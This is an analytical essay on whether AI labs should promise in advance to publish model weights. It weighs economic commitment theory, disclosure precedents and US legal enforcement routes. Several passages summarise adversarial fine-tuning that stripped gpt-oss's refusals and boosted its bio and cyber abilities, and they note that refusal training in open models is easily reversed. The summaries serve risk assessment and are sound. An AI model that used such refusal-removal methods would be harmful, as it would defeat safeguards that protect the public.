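OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until 2025. At the end of March, Sam Altman announced that an open-weight model would come out in the following months. In June he postponed it until later in the summer, saying that the research team had done something unexpected that would be worth the wait. In July, days before the planned launch, he delayed it again because he said the team needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and he gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, as saying the standard was so high because "this one can't be deprecated."

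OpenAI tested the model by trying to make it dangerous. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers had usually tested how often an open model refuses harmful requests, which shows little about what it can do once someone has modified it. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it practiced on hacking puzzles.

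The researchers compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open model, with browsing. In cybersecurity, it stayed below o3, and the extra training hardly helped. Neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

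OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach "High" capability, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company also found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. It published the weights on August 5, according to a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. The second delay had lasted about three weeks.

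This was a sensible use of a delay. The public lost little by waiting three weeks, and the tests rightly examined what the model could do for someone trying to misuse it. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated the danger, including that their training data was small and patchy and that they gave the model only basic tools. Tests before release also can't account for better methods of modifying the model that people develop later.

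The model passed, so this episode doesn't show whether OpenAI would have withheld it after a failure. Altman's announcement left room for delay because it gave a rough season rather than an exact date. A contract to deliver the weights in July would have forced the company to choose between finishing its tests and honoring the contract.

The Chinese lab Z.ai took a similar pause in August 2026. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights were public by October. Later that month, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 per attack, before users had received the fixes, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

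### Whether safeguards in open weights last

If a lab has promised to release a model's weights and later finds the release risky, adding safeguards beforehand would make it safe only if they withstand users' attempts to remove them.

Refusals are often easy to remove or get around. After Wallace and colleagues gave their model a further round of training, it complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. AISI met little resistance even when it tested recent open models without modifying them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but usually complied when the testers asked again.

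Some developers hardly try to block this kind of use. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. CAISI found the same weakness in GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, although that model seemed better than other Chinese open models at resisting attempts to hijack or trick it.

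A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, since an attacker then has to supply what is missing. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved some other biology data. But when Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, they found no clear difference in biological ability. Halving general biology data is a mild measure, so stricter filtering might still work, but a lab cannot yet count on filtering to make a future release safe.

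### When rivals have already released something similar

A rival's release changes the results of the worked example. Suppose that an equally capable model is already public and causes most of the harm, so that the lab's own release would add a loss of only 20 if the model is dangerous. Publishing now is then worth 18, compared with 9 for waiting. Promising to publish later reduces the value of waiting by only 1. With perfect tests, waiting for a full period is better than publishing now only if the lab's own release would add a loss of more than 110.

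How often labs are in this position depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. The gap may be larger than these figures suggest, since a LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to tests they can see.

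For hacking, the gap seems to be somewhat wider. AISI found that the best open models in mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated six to seven months in October 2026 using different tests. A few months can mean a large difference in capability. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged between steps 28 and 29. In another test, those American models ran code of their choice on the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

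So a lab with an average open model can often truthfully say that releasing it adds little danger. OpenAI had good grounds to say so about gpt-oss. A frontier lab cannot truthfully say this about its best model, though it may be able to in six months. Until then, as AISI points out, defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

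The objection also does little to support a promise made in advance, because the lab doesn't yet know what its rivals will have published by the time it has to deliver. If it waits, it will know, and it can publish if its model no longer adds much risk. Wallace and colleagues recommend looking at the total risk as well as the added risk, because a series of open models, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single lab having taken a large step.

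### When holding back is hard to undo

The argument so far treats withholding a model as the reversible choice. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disputed this in August 2026 in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay in which Meta also promised to resume publishing some open models. He argued that people, companies and governments keep one another in check as long as they have similar tools. For example, he argued that someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but that courts would become fairer if everyone had one. He said "the most dangerous scenario" was for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

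This could be irreversible because AI systems may learn to improve themselves. Zuckerberg suggests that such a system might come to use computing power a hundred times more efficiently. A lab with such a system could then command more intelligence than everyone else combined, even with a small share of the world's computers. Publishing the model later might not restore the balance. Zuckerberg told an interviewer that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others raise, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*.

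Counting option value does not always favor secrecy, because the lab must also count any permanent damage that delay could do. In the worked example with perfect tests, waiting beats publishing now by only 4. If a period of delay carried even a 3% chance of a permanent loss of 150 through concentrated power, the expected loss would be 4.5, and the lab should publish at once. Nobody knows whether the real chance is higher or lower than 3%, so this is a serious objection to long delays.

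It is a much weaker argument for promising to publish whatever the tests show. A lab that makes that promise for the second period waits just as long as a lab that keeps its options open, and the two act differently only if the tests find a danger. In that case, publishing the model does a net 140 units of harm, so the promise is justified only if withholding that one model would do more harm than that by concentrating power.

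A lab can also spread power without publishing weights. Most of Zuckerberg's plan is to offer personal agents to billions of people, free or cheaply, which a company can do from its own servers. Hosted access spreads power less than open weights do, but the lab can still reverse the release. If people worry that a lab will use a withheld model to pull ahead of everyone else, the lab can limit its own use of the model too. Zuckerberg himself writes that when American labs are more than a few months ahead, taking more time to reduce new risks may lead to safer solutions, and he has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for its releases.

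## When a fixed promise does better than case-by-case choice

The worked example has so far assumed that a lab left to choose case by case will act in the public interest. A real lab may instead keep a safe model closed for profit and give safety as the reason. If labs did this often enough, the public would be better off if they promised to publish their models regardless of test results, even though this would occasionally make a dangerous model available to everyone.

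### How often a lab would have to abuse its freedom

This case keeps the example's second-period benefit of 10 and loss of 150, but lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 2% and assumes that the lab's tests are perfect. These figures and the variations below are illustrations, not estimates. If the lab must publish whatever happens, society gets 10 minus an expected loss of 3, or 7. If the lab chooses freely and honestly, society gets 9.8, because the lab publishes only in the 98% of cases where the model is safe. But if the lab keeps a safe model closed for profit with probability t, society gets 9.8(1 − t). The promise does better once t exceeds about 0.29.

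For any chance of danger p, the promise does better when t is greater than 14p/(1 − p):

| Chance of danger | Value of a promise to publish regardless | Value of free choice by an honest lab | How often a free lab must close safe models before the promise does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.5 | 9.9 | More than 14% of the time |
| 2% | 7 | 9.8 | More than 29% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 9.5 | More than 74% |
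| 1 in 15 | 0 | 9.3 | Even 100% only makes them equal |
| 10% | −5 | 9 | The promise never does better |

If the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 15, the promise is worse than never releasing the model. If the possible loss were ten times as large, that limit would fall to 1 in 150. A fixed promise therefore makes sense only for models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and a lab can rarely be that sure about a model it has not built.

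Assuming perfect tests overstates the value of case-by-case choice. If the lab's tests catch only half of dangerous models, honest case-by-case choice is worth 8.4 at the 2% level, and the promise does better once t exceeds about 17%.

A promise to publish unless an independent tester finds a danger can beat both free choice and a promise to publish regardless. With a perfect tester, it is worth 9.8 however greedy the lab is. If the tester catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones, the promise is worth 9.03, which is better than free choice unless the lab would keep fewer than 8% of safe models closed. But with a poor tester that catches half of dangerous models and blocks a fifth of safe ones, the promise is worth 6.44, less than the 7 from publishing regardless.

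### How much freedom economists would leave

Central banks have a similar problem. Workers and employers agree on wages before the bank sets its policy, and the bank can then create jobs by letting prices rise faster than expected. Workers anticipate this and ask for more pay, so the country gets higher inflation and no extra jobs. A rigid rule against inflation would solve the problem, but it would also stop the bank from helping when a shock hits the economy.

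Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, considered appointing a central banker who cares more about stable prices, relative to jobs, than society does. Inflation falls because workers know the banker will be strict about it. But when shocks are large, employment swings too much because the banker does too little to steady it. Rogoff shows that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, so society should pick someone stricter than itself who still gives some weight to jobs.

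A lab could likewise give its release decisions to someone known to value openness more than the public does. In the example, a person with the public's values would publish if, after testing, the chance of danger were below 1 in 15. Someone who gave the benefits of openness twice as much weight would publish if it were below 2 in 15, and it would take a larger profit to tempt them to close a safe model. Developers could trust this person more, but the public would run more risk whenever the test results were worrying.

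Rogoff's result depends on the government leaving the banker alone. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, points out that this amounts to assuming the government would suffer unlimited political damage if it overruled the banker. In her 1992 model, the damage is limited. In normal times it still outweighs the benefit of overruling the banker, so the strict policy stands. In an extreme crisis the government would accept the damage, but the banker foresees this and relaxes the policy just enough that the government never actually overrules him.

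This result depends on the size of the penalty for overruling the banker. With no penalty, the banker would have no independence, and if overruling were impossible, nobody could make the banker give way. The two sides also have to agree on how bad the crisis is. For a lab, the model suggests letting the board overrule the lab's advocate of openness, but with a penalty large enough that it does so only for serious dangers. A banker can give way by degrees, whereas weights are either public or not. The advocate could still offer a short delay, or hosted access in the meantime.

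Lohmann argues that the penalty for breaking a commitment comes from the audience watching it. Voters can punish a government severely, but they will not follow a complicated excuse. Specialists have less power to punish, but they can tell a good excuse from a bad one. Germany's central bank announced a money supply target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it, but it explained each miss to the specialists who followed it, and its reputation did not suffer. Developers and researchers who have been promised a model's weights might judge a safety delay just as fairly if the lab showed them its evidence. But the lab may be unable to share that evidence if it details how the model helps with hacking or weapons.

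Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied what to do when only the person making the choice can see the reasons for it. Someone will have to divide a fixed sum between spending now, c, and saving, k. In advance, they want to maximise the average of

θU(c) + W(k),

where θ is how much they will turn out to need the money now, and U and W measure what spending and saving are worth to them. When the time comes, they learn θ, but they are also tempted to spend, and maximise

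θU(c) + βW(k)

instead, where β is less than 1. Nobody else can check θ. The problem is to decide which options the person should rule out beforehand.

The paper's answer is a minimum level of saving, with free choice above it. A tempted person whose real need is θ behaves just as an untempted person with a need of θ/β would. The extra spending might therefore be justified, unless θ/β is greater than any need a person could really have, in which case temptation must explain part of the spending and refusing it does no harm. The best minimum is a little stricter than this argument implies, and it rises as temptation grows. No other restriction is needed as long as F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) never falls as θ rises towards the cutoff, where F(θ) is the probability that the need is θ or less and f is its density. Otherwise, a more complicated set of restrictions does better.

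Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments that value public spending more than their citizens do, and arrive at a spending cap. For a lab tempted to exaggerate danger, the counterpart would be a cap on delay. The lab could postpone a release on its own judgment for up to a set number of months, and a lab with more to gain from closing its models would get fewer.

This argument works less well for AI because it relies on a known limit to how great an honest need can be. The paper notes that without such a limit, complete freedom may be best if extreme needs are common enough compared with the strength of the temptation. Nobody knows the longest delay an honest lab could need, and some models may never be safe to publish.

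The model also assumes that outsiders cannot verify the need. If they could, the person could sign a contract conditional on that need and lose nothing by committing. That is why a reliable independent tester does so well in the example.

### What breaking a promise should cost

Even without a tester, a promise can let a lab back out when it learns a model is dangerous, if the penalty for breaking the promise is the right size. Suppose a lab has promised to publish a model. Let g be what it would gain by keeping the model closed instead, and let h be what the lab itself would lose by releasing a dangerous one, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

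If the model is safe, breaking the promise gains the lab g, so it will publish only if the penalty is larger than g. If the model is dangerous, breaking the promise gains it g + h, so it will hold the model back only if the penalty is smaller than that. The right penalty therefore satisfies

g < penalty < g + h.

If g is 6 and h is 3, any penalty between 6 and 9 works. A penalty below 6 lets the lab close safe models for profit, and one above 9 makes it release dangerous models. The formula leaves out the harm to everyone else because the lab weighs only its own losses.

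But someone has to set the penalty before knowing how much the lab will gain by closing the model. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that g could be anything from 2 to 10 and h is 3. To make the lab publish a safe model when g is 10, the penalty must be more than 10. To let it hold back a dangerous model when g is 2, the penalty must be less than 5, so no single penalty does both. A penalty of 6 works only when g is between 3 and 6. If g is lower, the lab releases dangerous models, and if g is higher, it closes safe ones.

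A single penalty can work across the whole range only if h is greater than the gap between the highest and lowest values of g, which is 8 here. Making labs pay for more of the harm their models cause would raise h. This would discourage recklessness and also make it easier to find a penalty that leads a lab to keep a good promise but still lets it break a bad one.

Another approach is to reduce g. If a lab that withheld weights for safety reasons also had to stop selling access to the model, a false alarm would cost it the profit that tempted it to raise one. This rule would waste hosted access that, with good filters, might be both safe and useful, but such waste can be worthwhile. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the 2006 paper's results by showing that the best arrangement can include "money burning", even for the person whose need is greatest.

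Even a well-chosen penalty may fail if people don't expect it to work. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, modelled a government that faces a political penalty if it changes its fixed exchange rate. With the right penalty, it might devalue only after severe shocks, as society would want. But if workers expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages. Employers then cut jobs, which gives the government more reason to devalue. In one of Obstfeld's examples, the same penalty led to three possible outcomes. On his measure of loss, the intended outcome scored 0.87 and a permanently fixed rate 1, but the other two outcomes scored 2.4 and 3.3.

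A release promise could fail in the same way. Suppose closing a model gains the lab 3 if developers have built tools for it and 5 if they haven't, because a release that nobody uses is worth little to the lab. With a penalty of 4, the lab publishes if developers expected it to and closes the model if they didn't, so either expectation proves correct. With a penalty of 5.5, the lab would publish a safe model whatever developers expected and, with h at 3, could still hold back a dangerous one. Outsiders usually don't know enough about the lab's finances to choose that number. Obstfeld similarly thought that uncertainty about the economy made escape clauses look worse in practice.

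Heavy penalties for breaking a promise also discourage people from making one. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) identifies the damage from breaking a commitment as a key reason policymakers avoid strong ones. A lab that accepts a heavy penalty therefore shows some confidence that it will not need to break its promise. A lab that refuses may be planning to close its models, or it may just be honest about how little it knows.

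### Project Zero's deadline for publishing software flaws

Google's Project Zero team looks for security flaws in software made by Google and other companies. It reports each flaw privately to the software's maker and publishes the technical details after 90 days, even if the maker has not fixed it. Publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers, so in any one case the team might do better to wait. But if makers expected it to wait, they would have less reason to fix flaws quickly, the same problem as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example.

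The deadline has a good record. When the project began in 2014, fixing a flaw took about six months, according to SoftwareReviews. By the start of 2020, makers were fixing 97.7% of the flaws within the 90 days, according to a team post quoted in Security Magazine. These figures fit the theory that a fixed date gets results, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the deadline, because they measure different things and makers may also have sped up for other reasons.

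Google's Project Zero kept its word and published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products after the companies missed the deadline, which caused a controversy. In February 2015, it relaxed the rule, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). Deadlines would no longer fall on weekends or public holidays, and a company could get up to 14 more days if it named a specific day in that period to release its fix.

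Later changes mostly gave users more time or made the process easier to follow. From 2020, the team waited the full 90 days by default, even if the maker fixed the flaw sooner. In 2021, it added 30 days for users to install a fix before it published the details (Paganini, 2021, *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a "90+30" model*). Under Google Project Zero's current policy, the maker gets 7 days instead of 90 if attackers are using the flaw against users. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would publicly state, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product it affected and when the deadline would expire.

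Project Zero has therefore changed its promise several times but kept the deadline. It announced the changes as general rules, and most of the exceptions depend on dates or events that others can check. The team still decides whether to grant the 14-day extension, but a maker cannot get an open-ended delay by arguing that its case is special.

The comparison with AI fails mainly because Project Zero's deadline puts pressure on the software's maker, who can fix the flaw before the details come out. When a lab promises to publish a model, the deadline falls on the lab itself, and there may be no fix for a danger found in testing. Project Zero also knows at the start of the 90 days what it will publish, whereas a lab making a promise about future models does not. And a published flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the fix, but a dangerous model can stay useful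 to attackers for years.

The comparison works better for a lab that has finished a model with strong hacking abilities and sets a date for publishing its weights. Software makers could use the time to find and fix weaknesses in their products, and a firm date would give them a reason to hurry. If the model's main danger were biological, far fewer people could do anything useful before the deadline.

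### The Swiss franc floor

In September 2011, the Swiss National Bank made a promise that it later broke. The bank saw the franc's high value as an acute threat to the economy, so it announced that it would no longer tolerate a rate below 1.20 francs per euro. The bank said it would enforce this minimum "with the utmost determination" and was prepared to buy foreign currency "in unlimited quantities".

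A promise like this is easier to keep when people believe it. Traders who believe it have little reason to bet on a stronger franc, so the bank has to buy less foreign currency. Traders were doubtful at first. Jermann (2017), in *Financial Markets' Views about the Euro–Swiss Franc Floor*, used the prices of currency options to estimate the probability they gave to the policy lasting another three months. That probability was typically below 75% in the first few months, but had reached 95% by August 2014.

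The announcement did not say when the promise would end. In February 2014, the bank's vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, told a newspaper that the economic situation would have to be totally different before the bank dropped it, with significantly higher inflation and noticeably less upward pressure on the franc (investingLive, 2014). On January 12, 2015, he said that the policy "must remain the pillar of our monetary policy" (Bosley and Riecher, *SNB Officials Eating Words Risk Long-Lasting Market Indigestion*). Three days later, the bank abandoned it with immediate effect.

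The bank's chairman, Thomas Jordan, explained the decision that day in *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates* (Jordan, 2015). He said the minimum was "no longer justified" because the euro had fallen substantially against the dollar and had taken the franc down with it. But the bank was forecasting inflation of −0.1% for the year, so Danthine's condition about higher inflation had not been met. People could learn little about what the bank would do from an informal escape clause that it had mentioned in an interview and could ignore when it liked.

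The euro lost nearly 20% of its value against the franc that day (EUobserver, *Euro falls after Switzerland abandons currency cap*). At one point the franc had risen by as much as 41%, according to reports cited in *SNB Shocks Currency Market By Ending Swiss Franc-Euro Cap* (Burroughes, 2015). The turmoil took $100 billion off the value of leading Swiss shares, and a trade union federation feared job losses (Swissinfo, *Swiss National Bank scraps exchange rate ceiling*). Two foreign brokers, IG Group and Saxo Bank, made large losses and raised capital soon afterwards (LeapRate, *Algo traders worsened the Swiss Franc crisis of January 15, 2015*).

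People disagree about how far the market foresaw the end of the Swiss franc floor. Breedon, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Judgement Day*, call it a complete surprise to market participants. But Markus Hertrich and Heinz Zimmermann estimated from option prices that the probability of a break had risen to nearly 50% after August 2014, according to niepelt.ch's *On the Credibility of the Euro/Swiss Franc Floor*. Both could be right if traders doubted that the policy would last but had no idea when it would end. Specialists had little warning even though they could price the promise every day.

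Jordan later defended the secrecy in Central Banking's *Shock end to euro floor avoided 'enormous' speculative attack, says SNB's Jordan*. He said any advance signal would have set off an "enormous speculative attack", because traders would have rushed to buy francs while they were still cheap. The bank already held assets of around $750 billion and would have had to buy far more foreign currency for no benefit. He also denied that the decision had damaged the bank's reputation, and said that delaying it would have. Economists quoted by Bosley and Riecher were more critical, and one thought the bank could now hardly influence the franc with words alone.

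Jordan's argument for secrecy is reasonable, but it counts against making such an absolute promise. The bank had told people to rely on the promise without limit, and when it changed its mind, it could not warn them without making its position worse. The policy may still have been worthwhile. Jordan says Switzerland would have fallen into a depression without it, though he is not a neutral judge. In Obstfeld's terms, the political penalty for breaking the promise was high enough to make the bank keep it for more than three years, but not once keeping it threatened to become much more expensive.

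A lab that wants to delay publishing weights is in an easier position than the bank was. It can announce the delay as soon as it finds a problem, because nobody can force it to hand over the weights in the meantime. But it has less room for error, because it can't undo publication, while the bank could change course at any time. The bank was also trying to avoid mainly financial losses, whereas a lab that keeps a bad promise may harm people who had no part in making it.

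The franc floor is more like a promise to keep a model available through hosted access. Businesses come to depend on the arrangement, and the provider can end it overnight. But a lab doesn't have to worry about currency traders exploiting advance notice, so it has no comparable reason to withdraw a model without warning unless the model is doing serious harm.

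## What can hold a lab to its word

The ideal penalty for breaking a release promise would stop a lab from closing safe models for profit but still let it hold back dangerous ones. Nobody sets penalties for AI labs that way. Labs instead face a mix of old legal rules about bargains, gifts and advertising, and a few new ones about AI. The table describes the main routes, mostly under US law.

| Route | Who can act | What they must show | What they can win | Could it make a lab release a dangerous model? |
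|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party | Agreed terms and a breach | Usually money | Yes, if the damages are high enough |
| Reliance on a promise | Someone who acted on it | A clear promise, reasonable reliance and a loss | Often only the loss | Less likely |
| Charitable trust | Attorneys general, trustees, some donors | Misuse of a gift made for a specific charitable purpose | Return of assets, removal of managers | Unlikely |
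| Consumer protection law | Regulators, and customers under some state laws | A misleading claim that matters to customers | Orders, refunds, sometimes fines | No |
| Irrevocable licence | Anyone using the released version | That the licence covers their use | The right to keep using it | No, but it protects continued use of one already released |
| Laws on safety frameworks | State attorneys general, the European Commission | A missing framework, a failure to follow it or a false statement | Mainly fines | No |

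### Contracts and promises that people relied on

A contract binds a lab most firmly, because the other party can sue. That party has to show that both sides agreed to the terms, that each gave something in exchange, and that the lab broke the terms. A paid agreement to deliver a particular model's weights by a particular date would count as a contract, but a blog post promising that future models will be open usually wouldn't, because its readers have given the lab nothing.

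Courts normally award money for a broken contract and seldom order the company to perform it. A judge would be especially reluctant to order a release that the evidence showed to be dangerous. But having to pay damages can still lead a lab to release the model. In the earlier example, developers spend 4 on tools that bring in 10 if the lab publishes the weights and 1 if it doesn't. A court that gave them what they had been promised would award the difference, 9. The lab gains only 3 by closing a safe model, so it would publish. If the model proved dangerous, and releasing it would cost the lab another 3 in lawsuits and lost customers, the lab would gain 6 by closing it. That is still less than 9, so the lab would publish the dangerous model too.

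Developers without a contract can sometimes use promissory estoppel. Under this rule, US courts may enforce a clear promise if the person who made it should have expected others to act on it, someone reasonably did, and it would be unjust to leave them with the loss. The court can limit the award to what the developers lost by relying on the promise. Here that is 3, because they spent 4 and still earn 1. The lab gains 6 by closing a dangerous model, so it would still close one. But it gains only 3 by closing a safe model, so the award would barely deter it from doing so. Developers would also struggle to show that they relied reasonably on a promise if the lab had warned that its plans might change.

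Contracts can also prevent openness. In 2019 OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one of its models, which could not be open source during that year, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. Microsoft could have enforced the agreement if OpenAI had wanted to publish the model early, while outside developers who wanted the weights had only OpenAI's public statements about openness.

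### Musk v. Altman

A lab that begins as a charity may owe duties that an ordinary company does not. A gift of money for a specific charitable purpose can create a charitable trust, which requires whoever controls the money to use it for that purpose. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, tried to use this rule against the company, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking both by building a closed, profit-making company. OpenAI denied promising to remain a nonprofit forever, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Its lawyers argued that the donations had no conditions, The Decoder (2026) reported.

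The alleged promise was hard to prove because no single document recorded it. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers noted that the evidence was a series of emails, with no contract or gift document setting out terms, according to Courthouse News. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she found the emails "highly suggestive" but called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. She also strongly indicated that she would be inclined to stop the conversion if the donations had created a trust, according to Fortune (2025).

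Her January 2026 order explained that an attorney general, a trustee, the donor, or someone else with a special interest in the trust can bring such a case. Musk qualified as a donor even though his money had passed through intermediaries. A developer who had only built products on OpenAI's published research would probably not qualify, because the courts want to protect charities from lawsuits by the general public.

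Someone who can sue must then show that the donor meant to create a trust, that the trust held property and that it had a charitable purpose. A gift for an organisation's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift to a hospital for medical research can. OpenAI argued that Musk's donations were general gifts. Gonzalez Rogers thought a condition could count even if it matched what the organisation already planned to do, and left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached any conditions.

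The same order also addressed Musk's fraud claim. Under California law, a promise can be fraudulent if the person making it never intended to keep it. Musk relied on private notes in which Brockman discussed telling him that they were committed to the nonprofit, and wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a kind of for-profit company). A lab that sincerely promises to publish a model and withdraws the promise after alarming test results has not committed fraud under this rule. Fraud law only helps people who can prove that a lab's leaders never meant to keep their promise, and written evidence like Brockman's notes is rare.

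The trial did not settle any of this, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors reached that verdict on May 18, 2026, in less than two hours, after three weeks of testimony. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk had three years to bring the trust claim and filed the lawsuit in August 2024. He argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

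So no court has decided whether OpenAI's founders made a binding promise or whether they broke one. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). His chances look poor, because when someone should have noticed a breach is mainly a question of fact, and the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury, as quoted in Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Two law scholars, Murray and Andhov, expect the appeal to address only that narrow question of timing, in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026). They also think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties.

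The time limit on suing is a bigger obstacle for release promises than it may seem, because labs tend to retreat from openness in small steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and offered GPT-3 only through paid access in 2020. That September, Musk publicly said that Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 seemed "like the opposite of open". Someone who has made such a remark will find it hard to argue years later that they hadn't noticed the retreat. But if they sue at the first step, they may have little harm to show.

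Even if Musk had won, OpenAI would probably not have had to put a model's weights online. He wanted $150 billion to go to charity, the for-profit structure to be unwound and Altman to be removed from the board. A court asked to enforce openness itself would have had to consider that the founders tied openness to the public benefit and also wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". OpenAI could have argued that withholding a dangerous model served the purpose of Musk's gift.

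Public officials could act earlier. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year before it completed its restructuring in October 2025, according to Murray and Andhov. The nonprofit received a 26% stake in the new company and some special governance rights. Attorneys general do not need to have donated to a lab to intervene, but they could intervene here only because OpenAI began as a charity.

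### Safety promises as advertising

Most labs are ordinary companies that make many of their promises partly to attract customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choices, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. Customers cannot sue under the FTC's statute, but many states have similar laws that let them.

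These rules are better at enforcing promises to hold back than promises to release. If a lab advertises that it deploys a model only after certain tests, but skips them, the claim was false when customers read it. A lab that says it will open its next model is describing a plan, which it may later change without having lied.

In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding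 Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Both steps are demands for evidence and don't mean that the agency has found a false safety claim.

A company that makes a misleading claim to customers may have to stop making it, give refunds or accept an order it can be fined for breaking. None of these remedies would require a lab to publish a model's weights. But because the law penalizes misleading claims and not silence, a cautious lawyer might advise a lab to promise less. Customers would then see fewer false claims but know less about how the lab handles risk.

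### Licences that a lab cannot take back

An open licence gives people who already have a model's weights the legal right to use them. OpenAI released gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants perpetual, irrevocable copyright permission. Nobody can recall downloaded weights anyway, but without such a licence a lab could still threaten to sue a hospital or business that kept using them. Users who follow the licence's few conditions can safely keep using the weights even if the lab later changes its policy.

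If the lab discovers a danger after publication, it can't legally require even cooperative users to stop. It can only warn them and offer a safer version.

The licence covers only the released version. OpenAI could publish the successor to gpt-oss on stricter terms or keep it closed, and users of the old model would have no claim to it. Developers who expect more open models are relying on the lab's past practice. A lab could sign a contract to license future models on the same terms, but it would face the contract problem again and might owe large damages for holding back a dangerous model.

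### Laws that hold a lab to its own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to National Law Review. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

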